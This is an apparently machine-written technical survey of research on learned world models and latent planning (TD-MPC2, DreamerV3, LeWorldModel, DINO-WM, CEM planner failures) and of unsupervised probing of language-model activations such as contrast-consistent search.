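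Because LRC divides by the variance, a model can't improve its score by shrinking all its latents, but it can still do so by dropping whatever is hard to predict. In the lamp-and-coin world, with episodes that start at random lamp positions, the encoder that keeps everything has an LRC of 75%, because the coin makes up a quarter of the variance. Dividing the coin's number by ten raises LRC to 99.7%, and dropping the coin raises it to 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to read the physical state from the latents. They also compared LRC with the accuracy of rollouts decoded into physical states, and found a rank correlation of 0.81 across systems and tasks.

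TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards while their rollouts were badly wrong. This was clearest for the versions trained on images, whose rollouts strayed from the real episode within 30 steps. The test episodes used random actions, but that doesn't explain the result. LRC was no higher on episodes in which each system chose its own actions, except for LeWorldModel with images on Reacher.

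The same comparison on a wider range of tasks used a published version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56). With only 30 tasks, this result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.45 and 0.26. It also compares different tasks, so it can't show whether a better model would raise the reward on any one of them. Results on individual tasks are more informative. On most of the walking tasks, the reward was near its maximum while LRC was close to zero, even though this version received the true state.

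### How TD-MPC2 succeeds with a poor model

TD-MPC2's controller plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value function to evaluate the state at the end of those steps, so an error 30 steps into a rollout never enters the calculation. To test how much the learned value and policy contribute, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy outputs and planned with the frozen dynamics model alone. They scored each plan by decoding its predicted latents into physical states and measuring the distance to the goal. The maximum reward was about 1,000.

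| Task | Planning with the model trained on states | Planning with the model trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | about 900 | about 550 |
| CartPole | about 900 | about 400 |
| Reacher | about 950 | about 950 |

On the two swing-up tasks, planning with horizons of ten steps or fewer did little better than random actions. With horizons of 20 to 50 steps, the models trained on states matched the original controller, and those trained on images did much worse. Reacher needs a horizon of only one step, so errors do not build up. The comparison supports the view that the value and policy networks compensate for a poor dynamics model. Some of the shortfall may come from the decoder, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted to encoded latents, because predicted latents can drift away from those.

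A test that replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator shows that low LRC isn't always harmful. When the experimenters added noise to the simulator's transitions, reward fell along with LRC, although the probes still read the state perfectly. When they added noise to the encoder instead and kept the transitions exact, reward could stay high while LRC collapsed. A planner that observes the scene again after every action can recover from an error in its starting point, but LRC measures how far that error grows over 30 steps without correction.

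### Missing speeds and scrambled states

The models trained on images located objects well but recovered speeds poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express probe error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. In most cases it was 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for speeds.

To test whether missing speeds caused the poor rollouts, they trained new CartPole models that received the true speeds of the cart and the pole along with each image. During the test, the models got the speeds only at the start of each rollout.

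| LRC after 10 steps on CartPole | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Images | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Images and true speeds | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |

Adding the speeds closed most of the gap for TD-MPC2, but its reward hardly changed. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because the speeds reach only the part of the model that reads observations, not the part that predicts without them. LeWorldModel's rollouts were already accurate at ten steps, yet its reward was only 151 with images and 178 with the speeds added, compared with 757 when it received the true state. It has no learned value function, and swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps. LeWorldModel therefore performed poorly despite its high LRC over a short horizon, whereas TD-MPC2 performed well even when its LRC was low.

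A second intervention replaced the camera images with the five numbers that describe CartPole's state, passed through up to three layers of a fixed network. The network scrambles the numbers without losing information, so an encoder could in principle recover them exactly. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. The probe error for position rose from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two.

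Every input determined the full state, so missing information can't explain this failure. A suitable encoder may therefore exist without training finding it, and the identifiability theorems don't cover the optimizer or how long it runs. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used only one scrambling network per depth, so the exact depth at which LeWorldModel fails may depend on the network used. They present all these results as counterexamples to the belief that good control implies an accurate model. They chose the tasks to be easy, and three systems can't represent every design.

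### Whether a capable agent must contain a model

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support that belief. It applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals made of steps to complete in order, possibly with alternatives, such as "reach state A, then B, or else reach C". A goal's depth is its number of steps. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

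Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on how often an action will have a given result. Suppose an action in some state leads to the kitchen with probability 0.3, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter asks the agent to return to that state and take the action 100 times, and offers two ways to succeed: reach the kitchen at most k times, or reach it more than k times. The agent must signal its choice with its first move. For k = 20 a competent agent chooses "more than 20", and for k = 40 it chooses "at most 40". It switches at a value of k close to 30, and dividing that value by 100 gives an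 estimate of the probability. Repeating the procedure for every action and every pair of states gives the whole model.

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.105, and raising n to 501 reduces it to 0.033. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01 and n = 51, it is 0.021, twice the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. A second theorem shows that if all of an agent's goals must be achieved on the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

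Real agents fail at some goals entirely, which makes the bound useless. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the reconstruction still worked when the agent failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The second extension even covers an environment in which all states look identical. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent must choose correctly even though it can't see whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations. In the same environment, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying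 states. The guarantee therefore depends on success being checked against the true state from outside the agent.

### How the results fit together

Different models can be value equivalent, so correct values don't determine the model, but Richens and colleagues show that competence at enough goals does. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) connect these results by asking how many goals an agent's values must cover before only one model fits them.

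In a maze with one goal, the value of a place depends only on its distance from the goal, so values can't be used to tell which of two equally distant places an action leads to. The robot's kitchen and office can't be told apart for the same reason, because they have equal value. If the kitchen gave a reward of 1 and the office 0.8, the value of turning left would show which room it leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, a single goal is enough to determine where actions lead for almost every choice of rewards.

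Determining an environment's dynamics takes more goals when transitions are random. Suppose three possible next states are worth 1, 2 and 3. An action with an expected value of 2 could always lead to the second state, or it could lead to the first or third with equal probability. A second goal that makes the states worth 1, 0 and 1 distinguishes the two cases, because their expected values are then 0 and 1. With at least as many goals as states, almost every choice of rewards determines the dynamics, and fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. Extra policies or discount factors can't replace extra goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which, for any single reward function, the values of all policies at all discount factors leave the dynamics undetermined.

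They also extracted models from trained agents using P-learning, which keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds. For a Reacher agent trained to reach four positions, the extracted model's squared error was 0.00012 on a normalized scale, even though the error of the agent's values was 0.57. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model came close to the best possible reward on new goals, including reaching a given speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher rewards had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

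Two agents trained on MountainCar, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. One trained on position goals and the other on speed goals. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals encode similar models. However, a bias shared by the training or extraction methods could also produce the same error in both models.

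These findings are compatible with those of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who tested the component that designers call the world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns a model that an observer can reconstruct from the agent's choices. They stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. Because the reconstruction relies only on the agent's choices, it also can't show which component holds the information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that the world-model component lacks, and the drop in reward after they removed those networks fits that suggestion.

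The agents they tested also don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most learned a single task in an environment with continuous states, which many of them saw only through a camera. The version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks had fewer than three tasks per body on average, far short of the range of goals the theorem requires. LeWorldModel has no policy and depends on the planner its users attach.

A developer who wants to forecast an agent's behaviour therefore can't assume that its labelled world model is the right component to examine. A direct test would be to train TD-MPC2 on many goals in one environment, extract the model implied by its values, and compare that model's predictions with those of the built-in dynamics model. Neither group reports such a comparison. Letcher and colleagues worked with agents that received the true state, and their theory doesn't cover agents that see only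 part of it, so extraction from an agent that sees through a camera is also untested.

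## Planning inside the model

LeWorldModel relies entirely on a planner's search to choose actions. The search uses the model to evaluate thousands of action sequences, many unlike anything in the training data, and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. A plan's predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model mispredicts its outcome, and the search can't distinguish these cases by cost alone.

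### The cross-entropy method

Most planners for these models use the cross-entropy method (CEM), the search outlined at the start. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder, was released with typical planner settings. Its Push-T plans cover 25 time steps with two numbers per step, or 50 in total.

1. Start with a broad normal distribution for each of the 50 numbers.
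2. Draw 300 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Score each sequence by the distance of its final predicted latent from the goal's latent.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites, and set the mean and standard deviation of each number to those of the elites.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 30 iterations, then return the final means as the plan.

Suppose CEM is searching for a plan that is a single number a, with cost (a − 2)², and its first draws have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best tenth of the draws would lie between about 1.3 and 2.7, so the next draws would have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Further iterations would converge to 2. CEM converges to a false minimum in the same way.

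### How search selects errors

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a plan a as

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a)

where c(a) is the cost of the outcome the plan would really have and ε(a) is the prediction error. An error shared by all candidates changes no choice, so only the part that differs between them matters.

Suppose all 300 candidates are equally good, and their errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner then picks the candidate with the most negative error, which averages about −2.9σ, so it underestimates the cost of its chosen candidate by that much on average. The average underestimate is 0.85σ for three candidates and 3.8σ for 9,000. Jia and colleagues use the approximation σ√(2 log N) for N candidates, which gives 3.4σ for 300 and is accurate only for extremely large N. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith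 and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in business decisions: whoever picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

If all the candidate plans are equally good, only the forecast is less accurate. When bad plans outnumber good ones, the planner can also make a worse choice. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 0 and the other 299 have a true cost of 2. The planner picks the good plan almost every time when σ = 0.25, but only about 21% of the time when σ = 1. With 9,000 bad plans and σ still at 1, it picks the good plan about 4% of the time. A larger search helps only if it also finds more good plans.

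This calculation does not apply exactly to CEM, because CEM's candidates are not independent. Similar plans have similar errors, and each iteration draws new candidates near the best candidates from the previous one, so the whole search can converge on a region where the model understates the cost.

### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between a model's training loss and its usefulness for control. In the usual method, training maximizes the likelihood of the observed next states, while control separately maximizes reward. The training loss therefore doesn't distinguish errors that will affect the reward from those that won't.

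"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" (Lambert et al., 2020) compares likelihood with reward for 1,000 trained models of a cart-and-pole task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data from expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data covering the whole range of states, likelihood and reward had no clear relation. Lambert et al. then adjusted the last layer of one good cart-and-pole model (about 1% of its parameters) to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

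The standard argument for training on accuracy is a result called the simulation lemma. In the version given by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the model's error on its training data, and the other with the difference between the policy and the behaviour that produced those data. Accuracy therefore helps as long as the agent behaves much as it did during data collection, but a planner searches for better behaviour. Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on the problem into four families of remedies:

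- correcting for the difference between the training data and the situations the policy meets,
- treating model learning and control as a single problem of probabilistic inference,
- value equivalence,
- passing gradients through the planner, so that task performance trains the model directly.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) restates the problem for latent planners. It proves that if predicted and true cost differ by at most g for every candidate plan, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g. The bound holds because the chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost, and its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, which is at most g above the best plan's true cost.

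The average error on training data alone puts no limit on g. The lamp model trained without the switch, for example, fitted its data perfectly but could predict anything once somebody pressed the switch. There is a limit if the planner stays within the states that training covered. If no state is more than ten times as common in planning as in training, the mean squared error in planning is at most ten times the training error.

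Overestimating the best plan's cost can also hurt, because it can make the planner not choose that plan. The paper's inequality has a second term for this error, although the paper states that only underestimates hurt because the planner ignores a plan whose predicted cost is too high.

On Push-T, three training runs ended with nearly equal prediction losses (0.0089 to 0.0103) but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation between loss and success was 0.024. A measure of rollout accuracy on the states that the planner reaches correlated with success at 0.62, but choosing models by this measure did no better than choosing them by success. The evidence is thin because each setting had only three runs, and even with 100 test episodes, a success rate near 85% has a standard error of almost 4 points. The theorem implies only that a low average loss can't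 guarantee success, so the two may still be related in practice.

### Plans that get worse with more search

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of a longer search. They compare planning to optimizing an image until a classifier labels it a cat, which can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks that looks nothing like a cat. To test whether plans go wrong in the same way, they ran each planner once per problem and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting state.

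On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 planning iterations. It fell to 0.39 after the usual 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate plans from single iterations to compare predicted with true costs. At iteration 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so more than half of the predicted difference the planner used to choose between candidates was error.

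They repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner related to CEM that averages all candidates, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. The loss rate in the table is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, out of those solved by the plan from at least one iteration. The last column shows the effect of their proposed repair.

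| World model and task | Planner | Loss rate | Final success | Final success with the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
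| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 0% to 8%. The loss rate overstates the net decline in success, because some plans alternate between succeeding and failing as the search proceeds. On Wall, DINO-WM with CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at one iteration or another, but never more than about 83 at any single iteration. On Cube, the loss rate was 16%, but overall success fell only from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64.

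Scores computed from the model's own predictions barely separated the plans that still worked from those that failed. Tian and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, because most failing plans had realistic predicted endings. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

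Some of the failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data. Limiting actions to the training range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. On Cube, nearly all the actions were already within range, and the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model mispredicted.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a fix that tests whether a plan's actions fit the states the model predicts for them. They train a small inverse dynamics network g on real data to infer the agent's actions from two consecutive latents. During planning, they apply g to the predicted latents and compare the actions it infers with the planned ones.

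These world models predict one latent for every block of five actions, which complicates the comparison. If an agent moves one unit per unit of action, the blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) both move it five units and end in the same place. The two latents then determine the sum of the actions but not the individual ones, so a network that tried to recover each action would penalize good plans. The check therefore compares only the sums:

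r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

Here H is the number of blocks, ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted latents before and after block t, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in that block. The planner multiplies r by a weight and adds the result to the predicted cost.

The check raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 and reduced the loss rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping the search at its best iteration gave a success rate of 0.56, and penalizing disagreement among five predictors gave 0.61. None of the six combinations with low loss rates improved significantly with the check, and measured success fell in five of them, so Tian and colleagues recommend using those planners without it.

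Replanning also hides much of the problem. The released Wall procedure stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. Under that procedure, success was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On Cube, the check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 even with replanning.

Much of the failure on Wall came from mislabelled data. DINO-WM receives the agent's position as numbers along with each image. In the released recordings, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss was normal because the validation data contain the same mistake. Moving the agent ten units takes actions totalling five, but the predicted position changes by ten only if they total ten. Planners therefore chose actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions,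 CEM succeeded in 82% of problems without the check, with a loss rate of 5%.

A data error therefore partly explains the largest effect in the study, but it doesn't explain LeWorldModel's losses on Cube and Reacher. The check recovered most of the gain that correct labels gave, without using those labels. But it tests whether parts of the system agree with each other, so it can't catch a false prediction that fits the planned actions.

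### Good plans that the search never tries

A planner can also fail because it never samples a good plan. Jia and colleagues separate the two causes by using tasks with a known solution, such as a recorded demonstration. When CEM fails, they compute the predicted cost of the known solution. If that cost is lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, the planner would have chosen the solution if it had sampled it, so they classify the case as a search failure. Otherwise they classify it as a scoring failure.

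On Push-T with DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were search failures, as were 19 of 25 on Wall. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures were scoring failures. There the latent distance separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the real outcomes, but only 0.54 when applied to the predicted outcomes.

The remedy depends on the cause of failure. Drawing four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. Jia and colleagues also deliberately damaged DINO-WM by storing each of its predictor's parameters in only 4 bits. The share of scoring failures on a set of Push-T tasks rose from 22% to 91%, which shows that the cause of failure depends on the model as well as the task.

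The result on Wall can be reconciled with Tian and colleagues' finding that searching longer made plans worse there. CEM may settle on a plan whose cost the model underestimates, even though a working path through the door, which CEM never sampled, has an even lower predicted cost. The studies also used different sets of problems.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that the released search rarely tries the sustained movements in the Push-T training data. The search uses CEM, which draws the five actions of a block independently, so they largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the average action over a block is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data.

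Yin and colleagues' version draws one action per block and repeats it five times, with the same model, cost function and number of rollouts. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across nine combinations of model and task, and from 13 to 2 for DINO-WM on Wall. So at least 55% of the reported failures were avoidable without changing the model, with a lower confidence limit of 38%. Only some of these failures occurred because the original search missed a good plan. Repeated actions also resemble the training data more closely, so the new search may avoid some plans whose cost the model understates. Yin and colleagues count both kinds of failure as search error.

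### Errors that change the choice

Jia and colleagues' observation that shared errors don't matter is exact for errors in cost. Min and colleagues study the corresponding split for errors in the latents, in models that had not collapsed. They restore the simulator to the same state many times, execute a different action sequence each time, and compare the predicted final latents with the encoded real ones. The mean squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

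(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

Here pⱼ and zⱼ are the predicted and real latents for sequence j, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages over the K sequences. The first part, the centre error, is the same for all actions. The second, the response error, is the error in the predicted differences between actions.

Suppose three actions really lead to the latents (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the goal is (2, 0).

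| Predicted latents | Centre error | Response error | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5), (1, 5), (2, 5) | 25 | 0 | The third, which is correct |
| (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 2.67 | The first, which is the worst |

The model with the larger total error leads to the better choice. A centre error can still be harmful, however. If it shifted every prediction by 10 along the first coordinate, to (10, 0), (11, 0) and (12, 0), the first action's predicted outcome would be nearest the goal and the planner would choose that action.

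The main experiment covered four world models (PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA, which also predicts DINOv2 features) on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. For each task, the researchers took 256 starting states and 300 action sequences from each. They then replaced either the predicted centre or the predicted responses with the true ones, and measured how well the resulting costs ranked the sequences by their physical outcome.

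The centre error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the smaller response error improved both the ranking and the 30 best-scoring sequences more than correcting only the centre did. Correcting the centre did not reliably help more on either measure in any combination. In an earlier run with 64 starting states, correcting the centre for DINO-WM on Reacher removed 92% of the squared error but barely changed the rank correlation, from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the responses removed the other 8% and raised the correlation to 0.836.

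The result didn't hold on PushT and Reacher in a separate test with LeWorldModel. When the researchers executed the average of the 30 selected sequences, correcting the centre gave better results on both tasks. In the main experiment, all four models scored sequences that LeWorldModel's planner had proposed, which may differ from those their own planners would have searched.

Both corrections use the true future, so no working system could apply them. Min and colleagues therefore tried to train LeWorldModel to predict responses better, using six objectives across 72 training runs. On Reacher, one objective reduced the response error by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). No response objective produced a confirmed gain in planning on any task.

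### Latent distance as a goal cost

Distance in latent space can be a poor measure of progress toward a goal, even when the model's predictions are perfect. Min and colleagues tested this by replacing LeWorldModel's predicted final latents with encodings of the real outcomes of the same action sequences.

| Task | Rank correlation with physical error, predicted outcomes | Rank correlation with physical error, real outcomes |
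|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher and PushT, the encoder's latents contained most of the useful ordering, but prediction lost it. On Cube, latent distance was uninformative even for the true outcomes, and the same was true of the other four models. The sequences came from CEM's last iteration, after the search had discarded most poor plans, so latent distance may still guide the earlier iterations. LeWorldModel does solve about 64% of Cube episodes.

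*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares latent distance with true distance in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. Latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off. It averaged 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart and 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart, so a planner minimizing latent distance could move an agent that was far from its goal even farther away. Yet a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the same latents with an R² of 0.99. Prediction wasn't the limiting factor either, since the error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

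Singh then changed only the cost, without retraining the encoder or the dynamics model.

| Cost | Success on goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between latents | 26% |
| Distance between positions decoded from the latents | 88% |
| Number of steps between the two states, estimated by a small network | 98% |

The step-counting network predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the probe did, but it accounted for the wall between the rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, its cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, whereas latent distance was 4% lower.

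The order reversed on the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. Using decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the step-counting network reached only 34%, even after training on predicted as well as encoded latents. This model's predictions were less accurate, and Singh argues that such errors affect a linear probe less than a nonlinear network. The study covers one simple environment with one training run per model, but it shows that a planner can fail even with a good representation and good predictions.

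The cost also depends on which step of the rollout it measures. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vesessook and Yang point out that a planner often scores a plan at its last step but executes only the first few actions before planning again. A plan that starts in the wrong direction and returns later can score as well as a direct one, so an agent that executes only the start of each such plan may never make progress. Scoring the latent at the last executed step repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and summing the cost over the whole rollout helped on a wider set of tasks.

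On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the agent must first move away from the goal, no single latent cost achieved more than 26.5% success, even with an added value estimate. Giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a local controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

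## Consistency and reconstruction objectives on a language model's activations

An error in a robot's model shows up when a bad plan takes the robot to the wrong place, but a language model's answer to a hard question can't be checked this way when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have therefore tried to find out what a language model has learned by examining its internal representation, using objectives that need no labels.

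Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that a language model computes between the words it receives and the words it produces. Each layer computes one vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Most of the methods below leave the language model unchanged and train only a reader of its activations. With these methods, training can't change the activations to make them easier to read, so the collapse seen in latent prediction can't occur, but many different readers can get the same score.

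### Contrast-consistent search

A model trained on human text or human ratings may learn to repeat human mistakes. To get around this, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without using labels or the model's own answers.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question q into a contrast pair, such as x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No".
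2. Record the model's activation at the end of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, which removes the difference between the two words themselves.
3. Use a linear probe to convert each resulting vector φ into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(θᵀφ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function. This number stands for the probability that the text is true.
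4. Choose θ and b to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions.

The losses are

consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.5 would achieve this, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. The best constant output is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.20. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The confidence loss therefore discourages constant outputs, as VICReg's variance penalty does.

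Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy both conditions. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The losses don't determine whether a high output means yes or no, so the researchers scored CCS using whichever reading was more accurate.

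Placing wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe evidently relied on something in the activations that the misleading examples didn't disturb.

### Why any labelling satisfies both losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses have no special connection to truth. Give every question a label h(q) of 0 or 1 in any way at all, for example by tossing a coin. Let the probe output h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text. Then

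consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's answer to each question is the coin toss, and its loss is the lowest possible. (A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero.)

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing a probe's output p with 1 − p for both texts of any chosen questions reverses the sign of the error inside the consistency loss, so the squared error doesn't change. The confidence loss doesn't change either, provided it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original formula. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any desired set of answers at the same loss.

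The theorems don't show that such a probe can be linear, or that training will find it. But activations can easily have more dimensions than there are training texts, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) notes. If the activations are otherwise independent, a linear probe can then fit almost any labelling of the training questions. Which labelling it learns depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the arrangement of the activations.

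### Planted features

To see what CCS learns, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant features to its inputs. In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read each film review twice, once labelled "positive" and once labelled "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. CCS's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

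In the second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In the third, examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on new company texts but did well on other topics. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected. Its probes stayed accurate on the company texts, and they predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

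The first result is surprising because both texts of a pair end with the same added word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both the same output and fail the consistency test. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. Its average is 0.5 for each label, so step 2 of CCS leaves these values:

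| Added word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two texts of every pair now have opposite values on this coordinate, so a probe that uses it can satisfy both losses with answers that depend only on the added word.

### Salience and better normalization

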